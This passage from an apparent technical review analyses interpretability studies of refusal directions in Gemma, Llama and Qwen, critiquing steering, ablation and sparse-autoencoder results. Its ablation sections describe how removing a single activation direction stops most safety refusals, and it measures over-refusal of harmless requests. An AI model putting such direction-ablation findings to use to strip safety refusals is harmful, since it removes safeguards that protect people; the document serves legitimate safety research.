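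Röttger and colleagues built XSTest largely in this way, making small edits to safe prompts to create unsafe ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* extends the idea to two reasons for refusal. It matches each refused prompt with a control and keeps the topic the same across both reasons. Khindkar and Povarova avoid the baseline in another way, by training a classifier to separate two kinds of refused prompts directly.

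Even with matched controls, a direction can capture the edit that separates each unsafe prompt from its control. If every unsafe prompt mentioned a person and every control mentioned a computer program, the direction would partly represent that difference, so the edits have to vary. The categories also need similar topics and a common source, or the remaining differences between them could come from the prompts' topics or sources. With 32 refused prompts per category, the ten sets that now share a benign pool would need 320 new controls.

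## What happens when a model is pushed along one category's direction?

Joad and colleagues steered three models along each of the eleven directions. A strong push along almost any direction made the models refuse nearly every request, harmful or harmless, but the reason they gave for refusing depended on the direction. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control over whether a model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses. The difference in wording is well supported, at least in Gemma, but the evidence for a single control is weaker.

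### Steering at full strength

The experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. The 200 test prompts came in four groups of 50: harmful requests that the unsteered model refuses, harmful requests that it answers, harmless requests that it refuses, and harmless requests that it answers. An unsteered model should therefore refuse half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, so steering could raise or lower either rate.

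The WildGuard classifier labeled each reply as a refusal or not. Joad and colleagues checked it against three human annotators on replies to XSTest's 450 prompts. It matched the annotators on 96.3% of the 401 replies on which they agreed, and matched the majority on 89.5% of all replies. Some of the disputed replies were requests for more information. For example, when a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what food the friend likes, and WildGuard labeled this a refusal. Such labels could inflate the refusal rates for the incomplete direction in particular, since that direction makes models ask for clarification.

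Each cell in this table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused:

| Direction | Gemma, strength 100 | Llama, strength 2.5 | Qwen, strength 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Incomplete | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |
| Indeterminate | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 |
| Unsupported | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
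| The seven safety directions | 98–100 / 100 | 99–100 / 98–100 | 93–97 / 97–100 |

The clearest exception is the incomplete direction in Qwen, which left both rates close to where they started. But in a separate test, steering along this direction made Qwen answer 15 of 25 harmful prompts that it normally refuses. If those prompts are typical, Qwen would refuse only 20 of the 50 harmful requests it used to refuse, so it would have to refuse 30 of the 50 it used to answer for the total to stay the same. The incomplete direction also had the weakest effect in Llama, followed by the humanizing direction.

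Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, tested whether a large push in any direction would disrupt a model enough to make it refuse. They used three newer models of 8 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3) and combined directions for missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and false premises into one "abstention" direction. Adding this direction made the models withhold or qualify their answers to 78% to 100% of questions they normally answered, compared with at most 13% for a random direction of the same size. They tried only one random direction per model, but the difference is large.

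### Do the directions act as one control?

At full strength, most of the directions look alike because the models have almost nothing left to refuse. Accuracy, the share of harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered, can't tell them apart either. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, it is

accuracy = (1 + refusal rate − over-refusal rate) / 2.

A model that refuses everything scores 50%, as does an unsteered model on this test set. All 33 combinations of model and direction scored between 47.5% and 53.5%. This includes the incomplete direction in Qwen, which barely changed either rate.

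Weaker pushes are more informative. Joad and colleagues published these results for Gemma at four strengths:

| Direction | Harmful requests refused at strength 30 | Harmless refused at 10 | Harmless refused at 30 | Harmless refused at 60 | Harmless refused at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 95% | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Incomplete | 92% | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |
| Unsupported | 91% | 22% | 38% | 69% | 96% |
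| Indeterminate | 96% | 22% | 40% | 71% | 90% |
| CoCoNot's safety requests | 99% | 27% | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| General safety | 97% | 25% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | 99% | 21% | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 98% | 22% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Over-refusal | 95% | 24% | 65% | 96% | 98% |
| Crime assistance | 98% | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 98% | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

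At strength 30, the four non-safety directions cause 38% to 40% over-refusal and the seven safety directions cause 56% to 82%, which matches the two clusters in the cosine matrix. Refusal of harmful requests stays above 90% for every direction. In the same model and layer, Khindkar and Povarova found that harmful and neutral prompts lie about 146 units apart on average along the direction between them. A strength of 30 is about a fifth of that distance, and 100 is about two-thirds.

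The starting point for these figures is unclear. Joad and colleagues report that both rates are 50% without steering, but at strength 10 Gemma refuses only 20% to 29% of harmless requests. Steering towards refusal is unlikely to have halved over-refusal, so the strength table probably comes from a different set of prompts than the 50% figure. When they steered Gemma weakly with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into learned features, it refused 44% to 52% of harmless requests, as we would expect from a 50% start. We can use the strength table to compare directions, but not to measure how much each one increased refusal.

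The table also differs from the full-strength results by up to six percentage points at strength 100, so small differences between directions mean little. It also doesn't show why Joad and colleagues chose 100. Their stated rule was to take the smallest strength that produced at least 90% refusal of harmful requests while keeping over-refusal below a threshold, but ten of the eleven directions in the table already reach 90% at strength 10.

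The results at strengths 30 and 60 show that equal pushes along different directions can have different effects, which rules out the simplest version of a shared control. The part of each direction that is not common to all of them must also matter. The incomplete and over-refusal directions have similar cosines with the average of all eleven, so equal pushes along them move the activations about equally far along that average. Yet at strength 30, the incomplete direction causes 38% over-refusal and the over-refusal direction causes 65%.

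The directions could still work through the same control if some of them need a larger push. In that case, two directions that cause the same over-refusal should also cause the same refusal of harmful requests, even at different strengths. In Gemma, the humanizing direction at strength 60 and the crime assistance direction at strength 30 both cause 66% over-refusal, and the model refuses 100% and 98% of harmful requests, respectively. This fits a shared control, but the test is weak because Gemma already refuses 89% to 97% of harmful requests at strength 10, which leaves little room for the directions to differ.

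Llama would be a better test because it refuses fewer harmful requests, but its table has inconsistencies. At strength 1, the "incomplete" and "inappropriate topics" directions both cause 30% over-refusal, while Llama refuses 46% of harmful requests with "incomplete" and 60% with "inappropriate topics". This difference would be evidence against a single control if the table were reliable. Those rates imply accuracies of 58% and 65%, but the table gives 75% and 72%, which reverses their order. The table also starts from 44% refusal and 26% over-refusal instead of 50%. Joad and colleagues published no results for Llama between strengths 1 and 2.5, where most of the change occurs, and none for Qwen at lower strengths.

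They acknowledge in an appendix that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strength, but maintain that all of them follow the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A shared trade-off would not show that the directions work through the same mechanism, because several separate mechanisms could each make a model refuse, and all of them would eventually make it refuse harmless requests as well. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that successfully steering a model by adding a direction does not by itself establish that a single direction reliably controls refusal.

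A more direct test is to push a model along one direction and see which other refusals change. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) did this in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, using Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about invented things and harmful requests, each from 64 matched pairs of prompts that differed only in the part that called for a refusal. One pair asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a novel that does not exist.

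The effects on other kinds of refusal were uneven. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model answer more questions about invented things, but barely affected its refusals of harmful requests. Pushing along either the harm direction or the invented-things direction affected both other kinds of refusal. Random directions had no clear effect. If all three directions worked through one control, we would expect any push strong enough to weaken one kind of refusal to weaken the others too, unless some were much harder to weaken. Refusals of harmful requests may have been harder to weaken, since the model refused every such request before steering. But the ambiguity and harm directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.09, which is also consistent with the weak effect.

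Itai and colleagues also compared directions from their matched pairs with directions obtained the usual way, from refused and answered prompts in separate datasets. The matched-pair directions had consistently larger effects, but the test prompts were matched pairs built by the same procedure, which may have favoured those directions. The result still supports using matched controls, since a direction that contains less information about topic and source should need a smaller push to have the same effect.

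Moderate steering is also a poor way to get only one kind of refusal. A developer might strengthen the incomplete direction to make a model ask for a dog's weight more often before giving a dose. But with a push of 30 along that direction, Gemma refuses 38% of harmless requests, including many that are not missing any information.

### How the refusals differ

To compare the wording, Joad and colleagues had a language model sort the steered replies into five types. A reply could cite the model's limited capabilities, cite safety or ethics, treat the request as unclear, refuse without a reason, or not refuse at all. For each direction, they used 25 harmful prompts that the unsteered model refuses and reported the most common type, with its share of the replies. They call this share the direction's purity:

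| Direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | Capability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Incomplete | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Indeterminate | Capability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Capability, 80% |
| Unsupported | Capability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Capability, 84% |
| CoCoNot's safety requests | Safety, 56% | Safety, 68% | Safety, 96% |
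| Crime assistance | Safety, 88% | Safety, 92% | Safety, 100% |
| Hate speech | Safety, 72% | Safety, 88% | Safety, 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | Safety, 100% | Safety, 84% | Safety, 100% |
| Unqualified advice | Safety, 100% | Safety, 88% | Safety, 100% |
| General safety | Safety, 100% | Safety, 80% | Safety, 100% |
| Over-refusal | Safety, 60% | Safety, 84% | Safety, 100% |

Gemma shows the clearest pattern, as in Joad and colleagues' sample replies to a question about how to steal money from an old lady. When pushed along the humanizing direction, the model replied, "I am not capable of stealing money from an old lady", as if the user had asked it to commit the theft. With the incomplete direction, it said it did not understand and asked for more context. With the general safety direction, it called the theft illegal and immoral.

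The wording of a refusal doesn't always match the category the direction came from. Joad and colleagues classify indeterminate requests as underspecified, but steering Gemma along the indeterminate direction mostly produced capability refusals. This agrees with the cosine matrix, in which the indeterminate direction is closest to the unsupported one.

The link between direction and wording is much less reliable in Llama and Qwen than in Gemma. Of the four non-safety directions in Llama, only the incomplete direction had the expected reason as its most common result, and that reason appeared in just 60% of replies. The humanizing direction mostly led to safety refusals in both Llama and Qwen. Qwen gave capability refusals when pushed along the unsupported direction, but it answered most of the harmful requests when pushed along the incomplete direction.

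The safety results are hard to interpret because the prompts were harmful, and unsteered Gemma already gave safety reasons for 26 of the 50 prompts (52%) in the rewriting experiment. The 56% safety refusals from CoCoNot's safety direction may therefore not be a change. Unsteered Gemma gave capability reasons for only 6 prompts (12%), so the 100% capability refusals are a large change.

Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by steering on harmless questions that the models could answer. They applied the abstention direction and a safety direction at the same layer and strength, so neither factor could explain a difference in wording. Of the valid replies, 87% to 96% cited uncertainty, missing information or a false premise under the abstention direction, while 96% to 100% cited safety under the safety direction.

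One question was who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). When steered along the abstention direction, Gemma 3 called it a trick question and claimed that neither man had children. When steered along the safety direction, it refused, saying its answer would be "sexually suggestive". Neither reason was true, so the reason a steered model gives is not evidence of what is wrong with the request.

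*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports that steering changes the reason a model gives for refusing, as well as how often it refuses. Khindkar and Povarova used the direction for harmful requests to add safety language to refusals of questions about the model itself.

One possible explanation is that the directions partly represent the words the model is about to write. They come from activations just before the reply, which may already encode an opening such as "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". But an example from Itai and colleagues suggests that steering can change more than the opening phrase. They asked Qwen3-4B when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, without saying which bill. The unsteered model gave a confident but wrong answer. With the ambiguity direction added, its reasoning mentioned that there were several pieces of legislation,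 and it responded with a question about which one the user meant.

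## Does removing one category's direction stop refusals in the others?

Removing a direction from a model's activations shows whether the model needs it to refuse, while adding it shows only whether it can cause refusals. In two ablation experiments by Joad and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the model. Removing an effective safety direction stopped nearly all safety refusals in Gemma and Qwen. It also stopped between a quarter and three fifths of the refusals unrelated to safety in Gemma, and about three quarters of them in Qwen. The figures for Llama are too inconsistent to give a share.

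### What the geometry predicts

Let r₁ and r₂ be two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity c. Ablating r₁ turns r₂ into r₂ − c r₁. The squared length of this remainder is 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c², so

remaining length = √(1 − c²).

For hate speech and crime assistance in Gemma, the cosine c is 0.917 and the remaining length is 0.40. For general safety and incomplete requests, c is 0.127 and the remaining length is 0.99. The length falls slowly as the cosine rises. At 0.71, the average cosine within the safety cluster, 70% of the length remains.

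The earlier sections used 1 − c², which is smaller, because they measured the gap only along the original r₂. In the invented three-entry model, removing the danger direction changed the gap between refused and answered requests with a missing detail from (0, 4, 3) to (−1.92, 1.44, 3). The new gap has length 3.84, or 77% of the original 5, but its component along the old missing-detail direction is only 2.95, or 59%. Which number matters depends on whether later layers respond only to the old direction or to any remaining difference between the two kinds of request.

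Behaviour can't be predicted from either number alone. If a model refuses whenever some signal passes a threshold, losing a third of the signal could stop every refusal or none. Interactions between layers also make prediction difficult. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues showed that removing one direction can change the effect of another even when the two are perpendicular. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction not affect the other, and still found several refusal directions that met it.

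### Removing one safety direction

In the first experiment, Joad and colleagues removed a single direction and tested the model on eleven sets of prompts. Each set had 47 requests that Gemma normally refuses and 47 harmless ones that it normally answers. The table gives the percentage of the 47 normally refused requests that each model refused after the ablation. The second column gives the length that the formula predicts for each category's direction in Gemma if the general safety direction is removed.

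| Test set | Predicted length | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 0 | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Crime assistance | 0.68 | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0.72 | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| CoCoNot's safety requests | 0.75 | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.76 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Over-refusal | 0.77 | 4% | 30% | 6% |
| Unqualified advice | 0.86 | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Indeterminate | 0.95 | 45% | 49% | 28% |
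| Unsupported | 0.95 | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Humanizing | 0.97 | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 0.99 | 34% | 11% | 15% |

Refusal rates mostly fell close to zero on the safety sets and stayed at roughly 30% to 50% on the non-safety sets. Llama was the main exception on the safety sets, still refusing 43% of CoCoNot's safety requests and 30% of the XSTest requests. Incomplete requests were an exception among the non-safety sets, with Llama refusing only 11% of them and Qwen 15%.

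Joad and colleagues take the remaining non-safety refusals as evidence that these rely on something besides the safety direction. That seems right for Gemma, but removing the safety direction also stopped 58% of its non-safety refusals. Gemma normally refuses all 188 non-safety requests, and after the ablation it refused only 79. Refusals fell this much even though, based on the geometry, the ablation should leave at least 95% of each non-safety direction's length intact.

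The predicted lengths match the broad division between the clusters but miss much of the detail. About two thirds of the crime assistance direction should remain, yet Gemma stopped refusing all 47 crime requests. The incomplete direction should be almost unchanged, yet Gemma lost more refusals of incomplete requests than of any other non-safety kind. With 47 prompts per set, however, the difference between 34% and 45% could be due to chance.

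The table does not show how many refusals the ablation stopped in Llama and Qwen, because Joad and colleagues chose the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour. If Llama refuses 11% of incomplete requests after the ablation, it may have refused only slightly more before. The paper also reports that refusals of harmless requests dropped towards zero, but the harmless prompts were ones that Gemma already answered, so Gemma's refusal rate was zero from the start.

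### Which direction was it?

Joad and colleagues call the removed direction "safety-derived" without saying which of their directions it was. It was almost certainly not the general safety direction, because removing that one stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in their second experiment, while removing the unnamed direction stopped every refusal of hate speech and crime requests.

A better candidate for the unnamed direction, and probably the correct one, is a direction that the researchers built from a separate, fixed pool of WildGuardMix prompts. This direction comes only from safety data and works in all three models. In the second experiment, it stopped 92.4% of Qwen's safety refusals and 75.7% of its non-safety refusals. The unnamed direction averages 94% and 71% across the sets in the table above. The match is weaker in Gemma, where both directions stopped about 95% of safety refusals,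 but the fixed-pool direction stopped 25% of non-safety refusals and the unnamed one stopped 58%. The two experiments used different test prompts, which may explain the gap.

### Removing each category's direction in turn

For the second experiment, Joad and colleagues removed each of the eleven category directions separately and tested all of them on a common pool of prompts from every set. They kept prompts that had gone into any direction out of this pool. They used 227 requests that Gemma normally refuses and 232 that Qwen-7B normally refuses. Each cell gives the percentage of safety refusals that stopped, then the percentage of non-safety refusals that stopped:

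| Direction removed | Gemma | Llama | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 2.5 / 0.0 | 8.4 / 24.4 | 7.6 / 23.0 |
| Over-refusal | 0.6 / 3.1 | 33.1 / 52.2 | 96.8 / 81.1 |
| CoCoNot's safety requests | 0.0 / 1.6 | 21.7 / 51.1 | 71.5 / 33.8 |
| Crime assistance | 17.8 / 4.7 | 34.3 / 47.8 | 57.0 / 29.7 |
| Hate speech | 0.6 / 0.0 | 9.6 / 36.7 | 6.3 / 6.8 |
| Inappropriate topics | 1.8 / 0.0 | 6.6 / 33.3 | 0.6 / 5.4 |
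| Unqualified advice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.8 / 35.6 | 3.8 / 17.6 |
| Humanizing | 0.0 / 1.6 | 6.0 / 44.4 | 0.0 / 4.1 |
| Incomplete | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.2 / 36.7 | 0.0 / 4.1 |
| Indeterminate | 0.0 / 4.7 | 7.2 / 50.0 | 0.6 / 6.8 |
| Unsupported | 3.1 / 3.1 | 7.8 / 26.7 | 0.0 / 2.7 |

In Gemma, removing the "crime assistance" direction stopped 14.1% of refusals overall, and removing any one of the other ten directions stopped fewer than 5%. In Qwen-7B, the results ranged from 0.9% for the "unsupported" direction to 91.8% for the "over-refusal" direction. Despite its label, the "over-refusal" direction probably comes from XSTest's unsafe prompts.

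The main table in the paper gives 73.5% for that last figure, while the appendix gives 91.8%. The appendix figure is more credible because it corresponds to 213 of 232 requests and agrees with the separate results for the two clusters. No whole number of requests out of 232 rounds to 73.5%, so the main table's figure must come from a different set of prompts or be a mistake. The XSTest figures for Gemma and Llama also differ between the two tables. With either number, the over-refusal direction is the most effective of the eleven in Qwen-7B.

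### Ineffective or specific?

A refusal direction is specific to its category if removing it stops refusals in that category but not in the others. If refusals continue in its own category too, the direction is ineffective, and we can't conclude anything about the other categories from the test. Joad and colleagues see the near-zero results in Gemma as strong evidence for multiple refusal directions, since no category's direction carries over to the others, but the directions may fail to carry over because they don't work at all.

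Removing any one of most of Gemma's directions does little to stop refusals. Removing the direction for incomplete requests stopped none of the 227 refusals, including those of incomplete requests. Removing the hate speech direction stopped one.

The published figures are averages over clusters, so they do not show each direction's effect on its own category, but they do limit how large that effect could be. If the four non-safety sets have similar numbers of prompts, a direction that stopped every refusal in its own set and no others would score about 25% in the non-safety cluster. The highest non-safety score in Gemma is 4.7%. For the seven safety sets, the equivalent figure is about 14%, and only crime assistance reaches it, with 17.8%. That direction may have stopped nearly all refusals of crime requests and few others, or a few refusals in each safety set.

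Cosine similarity also predicts the effect of ablation poorly for crime assistance and hate speech. Their directions nearly coincide in Gemma, but removing the crime assistance direction stopped 14.1% of refusals, while removing the hate speech direction stopped 0.4%. If the effect of removing a direction were proportional to its overlap with whatever causes refusals, these two results should have been more similar. The model might refuse only above some threshold, with removal of the crime assistance direction pushing some requests just below it. The difference might also arise because the ablation acts throughout the network, while the cosine describes a single layer.

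The contrast is even sharper between the two directions from WildGuardMix, the general safety direction and the fixed-pool direction. Joad and colleagues computed each from 32 refused and 32 answered prompts. In Gemma, removing the general safety direction stopped 1.8% of refusals, while removing the fixed-pool direction stopped 75.8%. The main known difference is that they chose prompts for the general safety direction by Gemma's own behaviour, and prompts for the fixed-pool direction by the dataset's label for whether a response was a refusal. They do not report the cosine between these two directions, but directions from repeated samples of WildGuardMix had an average cosine of 0.98. Both are safety directions, so category cannot explain the fortyfold difference, and it may also have little to do with why the other directions failed in Gemma.

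Yet pushing Gemma strongly along any of these directions made it refuse more than 90% of requests. Both results are possible if a model refuses whenever either of two signals is strong. Adding one signal is then enough to cause a refusal, but if one is removed, the other can still cause it. Wollschläger and colleagues found independent directions for harmful requests alone, which is consistent with this explanation. Ablation can therefore fail even within one category, so a failure across categories does not by itself show that the categories use separate mechanisms.

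Some directions meet part of the standard for specificity. In Qwen-7B, removing the direction for CoCoNot's safety requests stopped 71.5% of safety refusals and 33.8% of non-safety refusals. Removing the crime assistance direction stopped 57.0% and 29.7%, respectively. Both removals were effective and had about twice the effect within the direction's own cluster, but stopping about a third of the refusals in the other cluster is still a substantial effect.

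The best example of removing a non-safety direction comes from Qwen-1.8B, a smaller model that Joad and colleagues tested on 256 requests it normally refuses. Removing its indeterminate direction stopped 51.1% of non-safety refusals and 15.1% of safety refusals. Removing its humanizing direction had a weaker effect, stopping 28.9% and 10.2% respectively. In the Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no non-safety direction was effective enough to run this test, so we don't know how removing those models' refusals over missing details would affect their safety refusals.

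An informal test of a different model found a more selective effect. The LessWrong post *experiments on refusal shape in llms* describes separate directions in Llama-2-7b-chat for harmful requests, such as how to make explosives, and for "policy" requests, such as demands to reveal the model's secret instructions. The two directions had a cosine of about 0.35, so removing one leaves about 94% of the other's length. After the harm direction was removed, the model accepted harmful requests but still rejected policy requests. The ablation therefore worked on its own category, which has not been shown for Gemma's category directions. But the post gives no refusal rates for this comparison, does not explain the result, and did not test whether removing one harm type's direction affects refusals of another. A follow-up post, *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, acknowledges that directions can differ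 geometrically without having different causes. Khindkar and Povarova also found largely selective effects in Gemma when they removed sparse autoencoder features for harmful requests or for questions about the model itself.

### The mixed-source direction

Joad and colleagues report that one direction computed from all eleven sets together suppresses refusals broadly in every model. In the "mixed-source" row of their main table, ablating this direction stopped 87.1% of refusals in Qwen-7B, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. If this holds, the categories would share a component that the individual directions capture poorly.

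The text describes this direction as coming from a round-robin pool, which takes the same number of prompts from each set in turn. But the appendix has much lower figures for round-robin pools, and the numbers in the main table match other directions:

| Source of the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mixed-source" row in the main table | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Round-robin pool, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
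| Round-robin pool, best of five samples | 63.8% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Filtered pool from all sets, average of five samples | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
| Filtered pool from all sets, best of five samples | 63.4% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Fixed pool from WildGuardMix only | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |

The Llama and Gemma figures in the main table each equal the best result from five samples of the filtered pools. The Qwen figure equals the result for the fixed WildGuardMix pool, which contains only safety refusals, not a mixture of categories. The row therefore combines different methods for different models.

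The round-robin averages support the weaker claim that a direction from a mixed pool usually stops a third to a half of refusals, and the outcome depends greatly on which prompts are in the sample. In Qwen-7B, the five round-robin samples ranged from 16.8% to 63.8%. Larger round-robin pools, with five prompts per set instead of three, did slightly worse on average in all three models.

Mixing categories also does not seem to explain why a direction works across them. In Qwen-7B, the safety-only pool stopped 75.7% of non-safety refusals, compared with an average of 40.3% for the filtered pools and 31.4% for the round-robin pools, although both of those included non-safety prompts. In Gemma, though, the filtered pools did somewhat better, stopping an average of 35.0% of non-safety refusals, compared with 25.0% for the safety-only pool.

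### How far the effect reaches in each model

The fixed WildGuardMix pool gives the best test of whether removing safety refusals also removes others, because the direction comes only from safety prompts and clearly works on safety refusals:

| Model | Safety refusals stopped | Non-safety refusals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 95.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 92.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B-Chat | 97.0% | 60.0% |
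| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 64.5% | 53.3% |

In **Gemma**, removing a direction that stopped nearly all safety refusals left three quarters of the non-safety refusals in place. In the first experiment only 42% remained, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but safety refusals fell much more than the others in both experiments. This is the strongest evidence from ablation that Gemma's non-safety refusals partly depend on something other than this direction. The evidence does not come from the eleven category directions, which were mostly ineffective.

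In Qwen-7B, removing a strong safety direction stopped three quarters of the non-safety refusals as well as the safety refusals. Removing the over-refusal direction had a similar effect. Weaker safety directions were more selective, so the overlap is not complete. Without published cosines for Qwen, readers cannot check whether its directions are also closer together than Gemma's.

In **Llama**, removing one category's direction probably stops some refusals in the others, but the size of the effect is unknown. In the second experiment, Joad and colleagues tested Llama on 256 requests that a Qwen model had refused. Llama normally refuses only 203 requests from the wider pool, so it would have answered at least 53 of the 256 anyway. That would explain why all eleven category directions, even the safety ones, appeared to stop more non-safety refusals than safety refusals. Joad and colleagues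 note that the non-safety figures were substantially lower on the requests Llama does refuse.

Subtracting those 53 requests does not fix the results, because Llama failed to refuse only 36 of the 256 after the general safety direction was removed, fewer than the 53 it supposedly answers with no intervention. The first experiment is no more reliable. Another version of its table has the same figures for Gemma, but shows Llama still refusing 42% of crime requests and 43% of hate speech requests after the ablation, instead of 11% and 2%.

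These differences determine what a developer would lose by removing safety refusals. Some of the non-safety refusals that stop are probably requests for a missing detail, which WildGuard can count as refusals. Without its safety refusals, Qwen-7B may be much more likely to give a dose for the dog without asking its weight. Gemma would probably still ask more often than Qwen-7B, but it would also lose some of these refusals.

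## Which internal features do the categories share?

Strong steering along most category directions makes a model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, even though the directions differ. Joad and colleagues explain this by proposing that each direction is a mixture of smaller features. In their account, all the directions share a core of features that make the model refuse, and each also contains features that affect the wording or relate to the topic. There is good evidence that several kinds of harmful request share features. The evidence for a large core that also covers refusals over missing information or inability is much weaker, and the published figure for the core's size cannot be right.

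### How a sparse autoencoder works

Joad and colleagues looked for these features with a sparse autoencoder, which has a large learned dictionary of features. Each feature in the dictionary is called a latent and has its own direction in the residual stream, the decoder direction. The network works in three steps:

1. **Encode:** it multiplies the activation x by a matrix, which gives one number per latent.
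2. **Select:** it sets every number below a threshold to zero. The few latents that remain are active, or "fire".
3. **Decode:** it multiplies each active latent's decoder direction by that latent's number and adds up the results.

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) writes this as z = f(W_enc x) for the first two steps and x̂ = W_dec z for the third. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most latents inactive.

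In the invented three-entry model from the first section, a shared latent could link two refusal directions. Suppose the model's dictionary has a refusing latent with direction (0, 1, 0), a danger latent with direction (1, 0, 0) and a missing-detail latent with direction (0, 0, 1). Decoding adds these directions to the average answered request, (1, 1, 2).

- **Refused dangerous request:** (4, 5, 2) = (1, 1, 2) + 4 × refusing + 3 × danger
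- **Refused request with a missing detail:** (1, 5, 5) = (1, 1, 2) + 4 × refusing + 3 × missing detail

The two category directions have a cosine similarity of 0.64, all of which comes from the refusing latent. Pushing along either direction strengthens that latent and so causes refusals. The other latent could determine the reason the model gives for refusing.

For Gemma-2-9B-IT, Joad and colleagues used Google's ready-made dictionaries for layers 9, 20 and 31, each with 16,384 latents. Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res* collection has several versions for a single layer, which differ in how many latents are active on an average token (from 14 to 186 at layer 9). Joad and colleagues do not say which versions they used. Khindkar and Povarova used a layer 20 version with an average of 91 active latents, which is listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such dictionaries.

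They scored each latent by how much more often it fires on refused prompts than on answered ones:

score = firing rate on refused harmful prompts − firing rate on answered benign prompts

A latent that fires on 24 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered prompts scores 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. "Harmful" here covers every prompt the model should not simply answer, including incomplete requests. The score does not depend on how strongly a latent fires. It also uses only the formatting token just before the reply, so it misses features active only while the model processes the request.

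### Steering with ten latents

For each category, Joad and colleagues averaged the decoder directions of the ten highest-scoring latents and steered the model along the result. They chose ten because smaller sets gave unstable results and larger ones added noisy latents. The test set was the balanced one from the earlier steering experiments, so both of Gemma's refusal rates start at 50%. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused:

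| Source of the ten latents | Gemma, strength 30 | Gemma, strength 60 | Llama, strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 70 / 59 | 94 / 95 | 68 / 81 |
| Incomplete | 66 / 55 | 89 / 81 | 77 / 95 |
| Indeterminate | 77 / 59 | 96 / 84 | 88 / 100 |
| Unsupported | 58 / 56 | 71 / 65 | 97 / 98 |
| CoCoNot's safety requests | 84 / 71 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 |
| Crime assistance | 79 / 59 | 100 / 97 | 59 / 98 |
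| Hate speech | 73 / 56 | 100 / 93 | 86 / 96 |
| Inappropriate topics | 77 / 49 | 100 / 95 | 95 / 99 |
| Unqualified advice | 72 / 57 | 97 / 86 | 83 / 100 |
| General safety | 89 / 70 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 |
| Over-refusal | 85 / 67 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 |

At strength 60, the ten highest-scoring latents were enough to make Gemma refuse most requests of both kinds. Directions built from randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects, which did not grow steadily with strength. The highest-scoring latents are therefore related to refusal.

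The results at strength 30 are evidence against a single control, although Joad and colleagues see the results overall as further evidence for one. With the latents for inappropriate topics, Gemma refused 27 percentage points more harmful requests and no more harmless ones. The latents for unsupported requests raised the two rates by 8 and 6 points. Differences in the size of the push can't fully explain this, because the incomplete, unsupported, hate speech and advice latents all produced 55% to 57% over-refusal, while refusal of harmful requests ranged from 58% to 73%. Each rate comes from only 100 prompts, so part of that spread is probably chance.

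The crime assistance latents made Llama refuse 98% of harmless requests but only 59% of harmful ones, even though these latents fire more often on refused harmful prompts. The dictionary may partly explain this result, since it was made for Llama 3.1, while the other experiments used Llama 3.

### Do the latents rebuild the category directions?

Joad and colleagues also checked whether the latents account for the directions found by difference in means. For each prompt, they took whichever of the category's top-ranked latents were active, multiplied each one's decoder direction by its activation, and added up the scaled directions. The average cosine similarity between these sums and the category direction ranged from 0.849 for CoCoNot's safety requests to 0.971 for humanizing requests.

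The researchers infer that the different directions draw on largely the same latents. But each direction is reconstructed from its own category's latents, so a good match is only weak evidence that the categories share them. The incomplete and over-refusal directions are about 94 degrees apart. Their reconstructions have average cosines of 0.853 and 0.969 with the originals, or angles of about 31 and 14 degrees, so typical reconstructions for the two categories must be at least 48 degrees apart, with a cosine of no more than 0.67. These reconstructions either use different latents or weight the same ones very differently.

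### How large is the shared core?

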